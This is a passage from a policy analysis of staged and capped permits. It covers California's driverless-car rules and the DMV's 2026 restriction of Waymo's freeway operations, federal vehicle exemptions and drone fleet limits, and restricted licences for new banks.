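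There is a reasonable case for this design. Adding cars on familiar streets increases exposure but should leave the failure rate per mile roughly unchanged, whereas moving onto freeways or into fog may change that rate. Most of the seven changes are ones that may affect the failure rate. The design's weakness is correlated failure, when many cars fail at once. In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars were on permitted streets, and the trouble came from how many there were.

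Some of the new rules become harder to meet as a fleet grows. From 1 July 2026, companies that run light driverless vehicles must certify that staff will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds whenever a car is on the road, and that they can immobilise a car or have it moved. A company that adds cars much faster than staff will eventually miss that deadline in a busy hour. Companies must also monitor their cars over a redundant communications network and describe what happens when the connection fails, the fault that caused the mass stoppage in Wuhan.

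New driving software is also not on the list, unless it involves one of the seven changes. The DMV can suspend a company that deploys undisclosed functions, but an ordinary update needs no approval. The omission is understandable because reviewing every update in advance would delay safety fixes, but it lets a company replace the software used to produce the evidence for its permit without a new review.

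### The power to restrict

Section 228.22 of the rules lets the DMV impose "incremental enforcement measures" when a problem does not justify suspending or revoking the whole permit. Among other measures, it can reduce the daily fleet in an area, narrow the operating limits by place, road type or weather, shorten the hours, or require a test driver or support worker in the car. The DMV no longer needs a company's consent for a fleet cut like the one Cruise accepted in August 2023. In California, the DMV imposes a cap after something has gone wrong, so a company that avoids problems may never have one.

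To end a restriction, the company sends the DMV data describing how it has dealt with the fault. The DMV must lift the restriction if it finds the data satisfactory. The rules set no threshold for what is satisfactory and do not require the company or the DMV to publish the data.

Under section 228.24, the DMV must give 30 days' notice in some cases and may act at once in others, depending on the grounds for the order. Section 228.26 governs the hearings.

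| | Order with 30 days' notice | Immediate order |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of grounds | Misleading information in an application or report; failure to answer the DMV's questions; unreasonable risk | Misrepresented safety information; undisclosed functions; an open federal recall of the driving software; imminent hazard |
| Time to request a hearing | 10 days, for a hearing before the order takes effect | 5 days |
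| When the DMV holds it | Before the order takes effect | Within 21 days of the request |
| Does a request pause the order? | No, but the DMV must postpone the order if it has not decided by the effective date | No |

The DMV's director or another DMV employee conducts the hearing, so a company that wants an independent judge would presumably have to go to court. The paragraph on immediate restrictions governs deployment permits but refers to dangerous testing, apparently by mistake. The mistake may never matter, because Section 228.24 clearly gives the DMV the same power over deployment.

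The new rules require companies to report some of the data San Francisco lacked in 2023, when the CPUC dismissed the city's incident reports as anecdotes. Every quarter, companies must report driverless cars that became stuck and the miles each car drove. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can also demand video and software details after an incident. It no longer requires companies to report every time a test car left autonomous mode, because those reports counted routine precautions alongside real failures and gave little insight into safety.

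The industry accepted the new rules. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, said that companies now had a "clear, workable path" to test and deploy. Companies and other commenters had also won changes during the drafting. The DMV dropped a plan to make truck companies submit every route, which commenters called burdensome, and returned testing permits to a two-year cycle. It justified dropping the route requirement partly by citing its stronger powers after a permit is in force. Its approach relies on noticing problems quickly and cutting back what a permit allows, and it soon had reason to do this with Waymo.

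### Waymo's expansion

Waymo was by far the largest operator in California. An analysis for the California State Assembly put its deployment mileage at 61.5 million since 2023, while all permit holders together drove about nine million test miles in the year to November 2025. That month, the DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area, which in Southern California had mostly stopped at the Los Angeles city limits, and Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways. CBS News reported that the company was already providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County and planned to open in San Diego in 2026 if the CPUC agreed.

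The CPUC's part of the process was slower. According to the CPUC's disposition letter (2026), Waymo filed a request on 28 January 2026 and supplemented it on 15 May, and staff in the Consumer Protection and Enforcement Division approved it effective 14 August, 198 days after the first filing. Staff worked under the 2020 decision, which sets no performance standard for expansion. Three days after Waymo filed the supplement, seven of its cars drove into a closed section of a Bay Area freeway. Staff approved the request soon after Waymo had put its cars back on freeways with new software. The CPUC leaves driving ability to the DMV, so its staff had little reason to assess the freeway problem themselves.

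### The spring incursions and the recall

Waymo cars in the Phoenix, Arizona, area drove past signs warning of ramp closures and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, as The Washington Times (2026) reported from the recall documents. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets.

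It is unclear who imposed that first restriction. The DMV refers to "a prior restriction" after the May incidents, but Waymo described its limits on freeway driving as voluntary in a statement that Quartz (2026) published in June. Both accounts may be true, since Waymo could have stopped first and the DMV could then have made the stop binding. The difference matters for what came next because a company that restricts itself can also decide when it has fixed the fault.

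Waymo's safety board decided on 8 June to recall the software, and NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety agency, listed 3,871 vehicles in the recall. Waymo said a car could enter a construction zone and keep driving at speed, either because it failed to recognise the zone or because it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The original filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), described the planned remedy in general terms, as better software and "additional operational protocols".

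The DMV's rules allowed a much harsher response, since the DMV may immediately suspend every vehicle covered by an open federal recall of a company's driving software. Waymo's recall covered thousands of cars for a fault that appeared on freeways, and the cars kept running on surface streets. A suspension would have removed them from streets where the fault posed little danger and given companies a reason to avoid recalls. Software recalls are a normal way to record a fix, so the DMV would be unwise to suspend vehicles automatically whenever a recall is open.

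The amended NHTSA *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the fix more fully. The new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures beforehand and to let remote staff help more when a car had entered one. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Press reports say freeway service returned in late July, so the earlier date may mark a limited restart.

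### The order of 11 November

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

On 11 November, the DMV restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, for deployment and for testing, so that no Waymo car could use a California freeway without a driver. In a statement reproduced in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. A finding of imminent hazard lets the DMV skip the notice period. With 30 days' notice, the cars could have stayed on the freeways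 until 11 December.

Popa noted that the order became public on 17 November, when a San Francisco newspaper reported it, six days after it took effect. Road crews had an obvious interest in learning sooner about the hazard and its removal.

In 2023 the DMV ended all of Cruise's driverless service after a serious injury and a dispute over withheld facts. In 2026 it restricted Waymo's permit six days after an incident in which nobody was hurt, and Waymo kept its surface-street service. An agency that can restrict a small part of a permit risks less by acting early, because a mistaken restriction harms the company and its passengers far less than a mistaken suspension. The DMV could also respond to a near miss, which the CPUC had no measure for in 2023.

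Waymo extended the pause to its other freeway markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Cruise had done much the same after its suspension. Waymo decides whether to return to freeways wherever no regulator has issued an order. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) found the cars still off the freeways on 30 November.

#### Was the order too strict?

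Waymo's overall safety record is strong. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, Waymo counted 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. On these numbers, a freeway ban might even do harm if passengers switched to human drivers.

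The figures do not establish how safe Waymo's cars are on freeways. Public freeway service had run for only about six months of the period they cover, so surface streets probably make up most of the total. A low average crash rate is also compatible with a high risk in one situation, such as a line of cones with workers behind it. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove. The total nearly reaches Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their calculation assumed a driver that does not change.

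The DMV's order bars only driverless operation, so Waymo can keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. This protects road workers and lets the company collect the evidence it needs to resume driverless operation there.

### Why the first fix failed

Neither Waymo nor the DMV has published a full explanation of the November incidents. The known facts suggest several causes, which may have combined.

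The repair may not have covered the police incident. According to the recall report, the new software improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. On Interstate 280, the obstacle was a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back or slow the vehicles behind them. Reports of the incident do not mention roadworks. If there were none, a car could have had the new software installed without the improvement taking effect.

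The repair was meant to handle closures like the one near Burlingame, but three cars still drove into it. Construction zones vary a great deal. The Phoenix incidents involved signs for ramp closures and the May incident involved cones across lanes, and a system corrected with those examples may still miss a different layout. This is a practical example of London and Danks's objection to component testing. Advance information about planned closures helps only if the crew works at the planned place and time.

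The second defect, in how the car ranks hazards, is harder to fix than a failure to detect them. Giving cones more priority means giving less to something else, such as a vehicle drifting into the car's lane. Engineers have to find a balance that works for every combination of hazards, and a change that fixes one case can make another worse.

Planetizen also cited Andrew Hawkins of The Verge, a technology news site, who noted that the industry had long expected freeways to be the easy part because they have no jaywalkers or turns across oncoming traffic. That expectation may have led companies to underestimate the difficult situations that do occur there. These are rare, so a car can drive many uneventful miles between them, and it meets them at high speed.

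The return to the freeways also could not have shown quickly whether the repair worked. Public freeway service ran for roughly 26 weeks before the May pause, and cars entered construction zones on three reported days. It then ran for about 14 weeks between late July and 5 November. At the earlier rate, one would expect 1.6 such days in 14 weeks, so even a useless repair had about a 20% chance of producing no such days over the whole period. One reported day in 14 weeks is just as compatible with a useless repair as with one that halved the risk. This calculation assumes a steady amount of freeway driving, and if Waymo drove more in the autumn, the repair may have helped somewhat.

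### What evidence should lift a restriction

The DMV has said that Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating limits. This requirement is sensibly broader than the fault that prompted the order. But it closely resembles what every company certifies when it first applies, which is that its software is designed to detect and respond to roadway situations in compliance with traffic law. Another such assurance would add little, so the quality of Waymo's evidence matters more than the wording of the requirement.

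Waymo should first explain why each car entered the closure on 5 November. If the cars never recognised the closure, the company needs better detection. If they recognised it and drove in anyway, the fault lies in how the software ranks hazards. Waymo should also explain why its tests before the summer return failed to predict the incident. Otherwise, the DMV cannot tell whether to trust the same tests more the second time.

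The DMV could measure the repair by counting separate closures. Freeway miles are the wrong measure because most of them contain no roadworks. Seven cars that pass through one closure are close to a single trial, because they face the same cones with the same software, as the events of 18 May illustrate.

Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars would meet 30 different closures a night across California. If they wrongly entered 1% of them, there would be an incursion about every three nights. At 0.1% there would be one about every 33 nights. The rule of three gives the testing time:

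| Highest incursion rate to exclude | Clean closures needed | Nights at 30 a night |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 1,000 |

Ten nights of clean driving would therefore rule out only a very poor system, and road testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest standard. A target near 0.1% seems feasible, particularly since specialists in test cars can seek out closures and so encounter more of them than a taxi would. If a specialist takes the wheel to keep the car out of a closure, that has to count as a failure. The DMV no longer routinely collects reports of such takeovers, so it would need to request them.

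For the risk that remains, the DMV could require evidence that an incursion would do little damage. A car that slows to walking pace and stops soon after it passes a cone is much less dangerous than one that continues at speed. The company could also stop other cars from following. The new rules already require companies to direct their fleets away from an area within two minutes of receiving an electronic message from emergency officials. If road crews could send the same kind of message, or if Waymo's own system sent one whenever a car entered a closure, six more cars might not repeat the first car's mistake.

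The test should include closures that Waymo's engineers did not use in developing the repair, and someone other than Waymo should check the results. Cruise's dealings with the DMV showed how much a regulator can miss when the company controls the recordings. The rules permit outside experts to review a safety case, and nothing obvious prevents the DMV from consulting them about a restriction too. Publishing the standard would also let road workers, passengers and rival companies see what Waymo had to achieve.

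The DMV could lift the freeway ban in stages. It could first replace the ban with a milder restriction, such as a small freeway fleet that runs only by day, when crews in many places close fewer lanes, and then relax that limit as the count of clean closures rises. Section 228.22 already lists smaller fleets and shorter hours among its measures, so the agency would need no new power. The restriction would then work as a cap with step-ups, which the ordinary California permit lacks.

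In September 2026, in rulemaking R.25-08-013, the CPUC proposed rules on how companies must notify it of changed operating limits and how they regain permission to carry passengers after a suspension. Its 2020 decision ties passenger service to the DMV permit but does not address a DMV order that restricts only part of that permit.

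## US federal limits on numbers: exempt vehicles and delivery drones

California's ordinary deployment permit limits where and when driverless cars may run, but not how many. Congress, by contrast, lets a carmaker sell no more than 2,500 vehicles a year that fall short of a federal safety standard, such as cars with no steering wheel. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed letting a company fly up to 100 delivery drones on a simple permit and requiring a more demanding certificate for larger fleets. A carmaker cannot raise its limit with a good safety record, but a drone company could exceed its limit by accepting closer oversight.

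### The 2,500-vehicle exemption

A manufacturer normally may not sell a vehicle in the United States unless it meets every applicable federal safety standard. Many of these standards assume a human driver and require, for example, a brake pedal and mirrors. A law known as 49 U.S.C. 30113 lets NHTSA grant temporary exemptions, and the agency's procedure for doing so is in Part 555 of its regulations. The manufacturer has to establish one of four grounds:

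- Compliance would cause it substantial economic hardship, and it has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or test a low-emission vehicle without lowering safety unreasonably.
- Compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

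NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the vehicle safety law. Only companies that built 10,000 vehicles or fewer in their most recent production year can use the hardship ground, and a hardship exemption lasts up to three years. On the other three grounds, an exemption lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. Holders can apply for renewal.

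The limit applies to the vehicles each manufacturer adds per year, so it does not cap the total number on the road. A company that uses its full allowance has 5,000 exempt vehicles after two years, and a renewal would let it add more. Ten companies could put 25,000 on the road in their first year.

### Nuro, the Cruise Origin and Zoox

Nuro, a California company that built small delivery robots for public roads, received the first exemption for a driverless vehicle in February 2020. Its R2 had no seats and a top speed of 25 miles per hour, and NHTSA excused it from requirements that included mirrors and a windshield. Nuro applied under the low-emission ground for exemption. It was allowed 5,000 vehicles over two years but built far fewer, and in 2024 it turned to licensing its driving software to other companies.

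GM and Cruise petitioned NHTSA in 2022 to exempt the Origin, a shuttle with facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA had not ruled on the petition more than two years later. GM stopped work on the Origin in July 2024, citing uncertainty about how regulators would treat its unusual design, and later withdrew the petition. By then Cruise had also lost its Californian driverless permits, so the slow federal decision was only part of its difficulties.

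Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, at first tried to do without an exemption. In 2022 it certified that its own vehicle, which also has facing seats and no manual controls, met the federal standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Just Auto reports that the agency in effect closed the case in 2025 by granting an exemption for demonstrations, on condition that Zoox removed or covered any claim that the vehicles met all the standards. NHTSA limited the exemption to a list of named vehicles, required a separate request for any others and barred Zoox from earning money by carrying passengers.

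Zoox applied for the commercial exemption on 22 August 2025. It asked to be excused from parts of eight standards, covering everything from windscreen wipers to brakes and crash protection, arguing that its vehicle would be just as safe overall (Federal Register, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*, 2026). NHTSA took public comments in March and April 2026 and announced its approval on 30 July, about eleven months after the application. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) calls Zoox the first and only driverless vehicle company with a commercial exemption. This overlooks Nuro, but Zoox is the first to receive one for carrying passengers.

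The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox had 105 when it received the approval. A fleet of about that size would need 12 years to drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, while a fleet of 2,500 would need about six months. A fleet at the legal limit could therefore produce good evidence about deaths, but the law provides no way to raise the limit based on that evidence.

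### What NHTSA could and could not judge

NHTSA compared the Zoox vehicle's equipment with what the standards require to decide whether it was as safe as a compliant car. For example, the agency could ask whether the vehicle stops in the same distance as a car with a brake pedal. It could not hold the driving software to a higher safety standard. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which NHTSA wrote that it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it decides on an exemption, and that no federal performance requirements exist for software that replaces a driver.

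This matters because the software is more likely to cause problems. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to driverless vehicle companies about what he called a clear pattern of their cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Zoox then recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, a hazard at the scene of a fire. NHTSA approved the exemption the same month. Cathy Chase, president of the campaign group Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there was "no evidence yet" that driverless vehicles are safe. Waymo's crash figures make that claim too strong, but they describe another company's software.

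NHTSA addressed the gap by attaching conditions to the exemption. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its vehicles operate and keep its remote operators in the United States. Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, and it needs state and local approval before it can charge for rides. NHTSA can adjust the conditions as it sees how the vehicles behave, and Morrison said it could withdraw the exemption over major safety problems.

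Under what NHTSA (2026) calls an "enhanced oversight condition", the agency will issue Zoox Operational Authorizations that it may update and expand as the technology matures. NHTSA had already explained in its request for comments that it could change operational terms by public letter, without restarting the exemption process. The agency can therefore change the operating limits, but it cannot use these authorizations to raise the annual limit of 2,500 vehicles, which Congress set.

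Reason objects that a regulator promising to develop its oversight alongside one company's technology may end up writing rules that suit that company. This is a real danger when the regulator has only one permit holder to learn from. NHTSA could reduce it by publishing the evidence behind each authorization, so that Zoox's rivals would know what they had to show.

### Ways around the limit

A driverless car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals needs no exemption, even if nobody uses them. Waymo's recall in June 2026 covered 3,871 such vehicles, more than Zoox is allowed to add in a year. The federal cap therefore limits vehicles with unusual equipment, while the software that causes most of the concern can spread without a federal limit. This gives a company that wants to grow quickly good reason to keep a steering wheel that its passengers do not need.

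Tesla may avoid the limit for its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without human controls. It has begun producing the vehicle but has not applied for an exemption. Axios reports that Tesla is betting the government will remove the rules that stand in its way, which would let the company certify the vehicle itself. Rob Grant, a former Cruise executive, told Axios that the Zoox ruling strengthens Tesla's position because NHTSA has now stated that driving performance is not central to meeting the standards. Zoox's experience after 2022 suggests that certifying too early can be risky, but the standards may soon change.

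NHTSA is rewriting the vehicle rules from which companies seek exemptions. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists proposed changes to the rules on brakes, gear shifting and windscreen wiping, with others planned for mirrors, lighting and displays. The agency expects that companies may no longer need individual exemptions once these changes are complete. It has also issued a rule that lets its administrator extend an exemption to vehicles built before the exemption took effect, which helps companies such as Zoox that already have a small fleet. Robomart has applied for an exemption for a low-speed driverless vehicle.

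If the equipment rules change, the 2,500 limit will lose most of its effect on driverless cars. NHTSA is paying for a three-year, $5 million project to help write the first performance standards for driving software, which Morrison expects by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. The equipment rules could well change sooner, which would leave the federal government with neither an effective limit on numbers nor a test of driving ability until the performance standards follow. State permits would be the main control in the meantime. The department wants a single national standard to replace what it calls a patchwork.

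Congress could also raise the limit. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised it to 25,000 vehicles a year, then 50,000 and finally 100,000. These increases would have followed a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the cars performed. The Senate never passed a matching bill. A House bill of early 2026 with the same name proposed 90,000 vehicles a year for each manufacturer, 36 times the existing limit of 2,500. That limit was still in place when NHTSA approved Zoox that July.

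Carmakers have a plausible economic argument for a higher limit. A vehicle designed from scratch needs its own factory, which is expensive to run for 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox has said its Californian plant could eventually build 10,000 a year. But the same argument would apply equally to a vehicle with a poor safety record. A bill could tie each increase to crash data instead of to a date, which would make the exemption much more like a capped permit.

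### Permits and certificates for drones

Under existing FAA rules, a drone operator must normally keep the aircraft in sight. Flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) requires a waiver or exemption, which the FAA considers case by case. AUVSI, a trade association, complains in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that this has slowed innovation and made it hard to grow. On 7 August 2025, the FAA published a proposed replacement, Part 108. It would cover flights at or below 400 feet by aircraft that weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load and carry no people.

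The FAA would offer two kinds of approval. The operating permit is for lower-risk flights, and the agency says it could issue one promptly. A permit would limit the number of active aircraft, their weight and the population density beneath them. The FAA divides the country into five density categories, from remote land in Category 1 to the downtowns of major cities in Category 5. The ceilings below come from *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a summary of the proposal by the law firm DLA Piper.

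| Activity | Most active aircraft | Maximum weight | Densest category allowed | Can a certificate allow more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 lb | 3 | Yes |
| Agriculture | 10 (disputed) | 1,320 lb | 1 | Yes |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 lb | 3 | Yes |
| Civic interest, such as public safety | 25 | 110 lb | 3 | Yes |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 lb | 1 | No |
| Demonstration | 50 | 110 lb | 2 | No |
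| Flight testing | No limit | 1,320 lb | 1 | No |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 lb | 3 | No |

The agriculture figure is uncertain because another law firm, Pillsbury, gives 25 aircraft. The other entries follow a pattern in which heavy aircraft may fly only over nearly empty land and lighter ones may fly over suburbs. Flight testing needs no fleet limit because the FAA confines it to places with very few people.

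The last column divides the activities into two groups. For delivery, agriculture, surveying and civic work, an operator would need a certificate to exceed the ceiling. The FAA would issue no certificates for training, demonstrations, testing or recreation, so operators could not exceed the ceilings for those activities under Part 108.

### Why a company would move to a certificate

A delivery company would need a certificate instead of a permit if it wanted to fly more than 100 drones, carry heavier loads or serve dense parts of a city. Supply Chain Dive reports that the FAA expects permit holders to deliver mostly to single-family homes and housing developments. With a certificate, a delivery drone could weigh up to 110 pounds and fly over areas in every density category, including apartment blocks and downtown areas.

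In return, the company would face a thorough review before approval and more oversight afterwards. It would have to run a training programme that the FAA accepts, pass validation tests and set up a safety management system, a formal process for finding and correcting hazards. A firm with six drones over farmland would gain little from this, but a national delivery company would probably need many of the same procedures anyway.

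Even a permit involves more than a limit on numbers. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, every operator would need approval for the area where it plans to fly and would have to give the agency an approximate number of daily flights. Operators would also report each drone's total flight hours, along with unplanned landings, losses of control and any operation that caused more than $500 in property damage. The FAA could use these reports to calculate each operator's failures per flight hour.

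### Is 100 the right number?

The FAA's general reason for the two levels is that risk grows with an aircraft's size, weight and speed and with the size of the fleet, so officials should spend their time on the larger operations. This justifies having a cutoff, but the fact sheet gives no reason for the individual numbers, such as why the cutoff for delivery drones is 100 instead of 80 or 150.

Drone companies criticized the fleet limits at a meeting of the Commercial Drone Alliance, an industry group. Zoldi reports in *Grounded or Cleared for Takeoff?* that speakers called the 100-aircraft limit arbitrary and a regulatory cliff, since one more drone could put a company under very different rules. A small company might win a contract that suddenly doubles its fleet and then have to wait for a certificate. One participant had needed 16 months to get certified under Part 135, the existing rules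 for small air carriers, and considered that fast.

The proposal could also impose tighter limits on some operators than they face now. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* points out that public safety agencies can already obtain nationwide waivers with no fleet limit, while the proposed permit would limit them to 25 aircraft.

Any fixed number will look arbitrary to a company just above it. The complaint about delay is stronger, because the FAA could fix it without giving up the limit. It could let a company apply for a certificate at, say, 70 aircraft and allow a temporary increase while officials review the application. It could also phase in the obligations, requiring a safety management system at 50 aircraft and validation tests at 100. Small operators might dislike the first step, but no company would face all the obligations at once.

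The critics also argue that fleet size is a poor measure of risk, and they are partly right. A small fleet in constant use can pose more risk than a larger one that flies less, especially if the small fleet flies over suburbs and the larger one over scattered farms, where a falling drone is less likely to hit somebody. The FAA will already know the approximate number of daily flights and the population density category, so it could cap flights instead of drones and adjust the cap for density.

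However, a limit on aircraft, unlike a limit on flights, restricts how many drones can be in the air when a shared fault occurs. A company with 1,000 flights a day might spread them evenly or launch hundreds before dinner, when a software error would affect every drone then flying. Aircraft are also easier for an inspector to count. The best rule would probably limit both aircraft and flights.

Neither measure covers faults that operators share. Under the proposal, companies would use automated data services, either their own or purchased, to keep their drones apart from one another and from crewed aircraft. If twenty permit holders with 100 drones each bought the same service, a single failure could disrupt 2,000 aircraft while every company stayed within its fleet limit. AI agents from different companies raise the same problem when they run on one model. The FAA proposes to approve and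 regulate the service providers directly and to require reports when a service fails, which is more useful here than a lower fleet limit.

### The final rule

The ceilings are still proposals. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July. Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal to finish the rule, so the deadline is 7 December. The FAA missed an earlier deadline of 2 April set by an executive order.

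The FAA reopened public comments in January 2026, but only on how crewed aircraft should make themselves visible to drones and who should give way. Leaving out fleet size is weak evidence that the ceilings will survive, since the agency already had the industry's objections from the first round and could change the numbers without another. Delivery companies would not come under the new rules as soon as they are published, because the FAA has stated that drone deliveries will continue under Part 135 until it has issued the final rule and completed other preparatory work.

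### A fixed limit and a threshold

The 2,500-vehicle limit protects the public even if NHTSA is too optimistic about a company. The agency has no power to raise it, whether in response to lobbying or to good evidence. If Zoox drove 300 million miles with few injuries, NHTSA could widen the company's operating limits and renew its exemption, but Zoox could still add only 2,500 vehicles a year. Because only Congress can change the number, it is also likely to change rarely and by a large amount, as in the proposed jump to 90,000. An agency that could raise the limit to 5,000 and then to 10,000 would learn something at each step.

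The FAA's threshold leaves more room for growth and gives a growing company a reason to stay inside the system, whereas the fixed limit encourages carmakers to avoid the exemption altogether. But passing the threshold depends mainly on how the company is organised. The FAA's listed requirements for a certificate do not include a record of safe flying under a permit, so a company could in principle apply before making any deliveries.

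The permit reports could supply such a record. A fleet of 100 drones that each fly two hours a day accumulates 73,000 flight hours in a year. If none lost control, the rule of three would put the rate of such failures below about one in 24,000 hours. The FAA could require a result like this before a company moves from suburbs to a downtown, but let a surveying company go from 25 drones to 30 over the same fields on much less evidence.

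## Banks that start under a deposit limit, and one stopped from growing

Under the FAA's proposal, a delivery company could stay at the limit of 100 drones indefinitely. Britain and Australia instead let new banks hold only a very small sum in deposits and expected them to qualify for full permission within a year or two, or leave the business. Singapore started its digital banks under a higher limit, set no deadline and planned to raise the limit in steps. In 2018 the US Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest banks, from growing until it had repaired its management.

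### Why regulators start banks small

A bank owes its depositors their money back, whatever happens to the loans it has made. New banks are more likely than old ones to fail to repay. Most expect to lose money at first, and *ADIs* (2021), a guide from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, warns that they depend on raising more capital and can run out of it quickly. New banks also struggle to get started, because investors hesitate to fund a bank without a licence and regulators will not fully license a bank without money or staff. A restricted licence gives the founders something to show investors, and a deposit cap limits the damage if the bank fails before it is fully licensed.

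The British figures below come from the Bank of England's guidance, updated in March 2026. The Singaporean figures come from the *Digital Full Bank Framework*, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued in 2019 when it opened the market. The Australian column gives the rules of August 2021, the last version before APRA decided to abolish the restricted licence.

| | UK: "mobilisation" | Australia: restricted licence | Singapore: restricted digital full bank |
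|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on all deposits | £50,000 | A$2 million | S$50 million at entry, then rising |
| Cap per customer | No separate cap | A$250,000 | S$75,000 |
| Time limit | 12 months | 2 years | None |
| Test for a step-up | Complete the conditions in the authorisation letter | Launch a deposit product and a product that earns income, and meet the rules for new banks | MAS's judgement of risk control, loan quality, service and finances |
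| If the bank fails the test | Regulators may remove its authorisation, or it may cancel | Repay depositors, after which APRA revokes the licence | Wind up under an exit plan filed in advance |

### Britain: a year to finish building

The British limit of £50,000 applies to the combined deposits of all a bank's customers, and is less than the national deposit insurance scheme would repay to one of them. Deposits that small are enough to check that payments arrive and that the app displays the right balance, but they show almost nothing about whether the bank lends wisely or could survive a rush of withdrawals.

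Banks use the year mainly to finish setting up. A bank that enters mobilisation needs a complete business plan and enough capital for the restricted stage, but only an outline of how it will build its computer systems. Before it can leave mobilisation, the systems must work, the senior staff must be in place, and the bank must have analysed how it could close while still solvent. The regulators set the conditions when they authorise the bank, so it knows from the start what it must finish.

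A bank must apply to lift the limit at least three months before the one-year deadline, which leaves nine months for the work. The regulators usually need at least three months to assess the application and by law may take six, so a bank that applies as late as the rules allow could miss the deadline through no fault of its own. The Bank of England warns that new banks often underestimate the time they need, especially for IT.

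Some banks do have their deposit limit removed. MoneyAge's *Recognise Bank confirms removal of deposit restrictions by PRA* reports that the PRA lifted the business lender's limit during the pandemic, a month after the bank raised £14 million, and that the bank was preparing to offer savings accounts to the public. The share of banks that reach this point is harder to find. Forvis Mazars' *PRA’s approach to supervision of new and growing banks* counts 22 new British banks authorised from 2013 to about 2020, but mobilisation is optional, so the total may include banks that never went through it.

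Revolut, a payments company with millions of British customers, entered mobilisation in July 2024 and was still there a year later. FinTech Futures' *Revolut secures UK banking licence with restrictions, enters mobilisation stage* reported that the company told customers nothing would change for them, because they could keep using their existing electronic-money accounts. The cap applied only to the new bank, not to the rest of the business. An AI company could likewise run a small capped agent service beside a large uncapped one, unless the permit covered both.

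### Australia: seven restricted licences and the failure of Xinja

Australia introduced its restricted licence in 2018. Total deposits were capped at A$2 million and each customer's at A$250,000, so eight people could fill the limit. Under the 2021 rules, depositors had to have a personal connection to the bank, usually as staff, relatives or friends. The bank needed at least A$4 million in capital, twice its deposit limit, with about A$1 million of that reserved to pay for closing down. It also had to hold enough cash and similar assets to repay every insured deposit.

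The licence required an exit plan. Before taking deposits, a bank had to show it could repay them from its own money while still solvent, without relying on the government's deposit guarantee. It also had to publish the date by which it would either win a full licence or leave banking. APRA expected a bank that missed its milestones to close.

These rules made failure under the cap nearly harmless, but the best-known failure, Xinja's, came after its cap was lifted. Xinja, a bank that operated through a phone app, received a full licence in September 2019, less than a year after its restricted one. In January 2020 it launched a savings account with a high interest rate, and deposits grew rapidly. Xinja had no income from loans to cover the interest it was paying, so each new deposit added to its losses. That March it announced an investment from Dubai, but the money never arrived.

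In December 2020 Xinja announced that it would return all deposits and give up its licence. According to the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2022), it then had 37,884 customers and more than A$252 million in deposits, about 126 times the restricted cap. By mid-January it had repaid nearly all of the money and transferred the last 4,176 accounts, which held A$65,809 in total, to the large bank NAB. Its shareholders bore the loss. According to FX News Group's *APRA extends IN1Bank’s licence as restricted ADI*, no Australian bank had returned its deposits in this way before.

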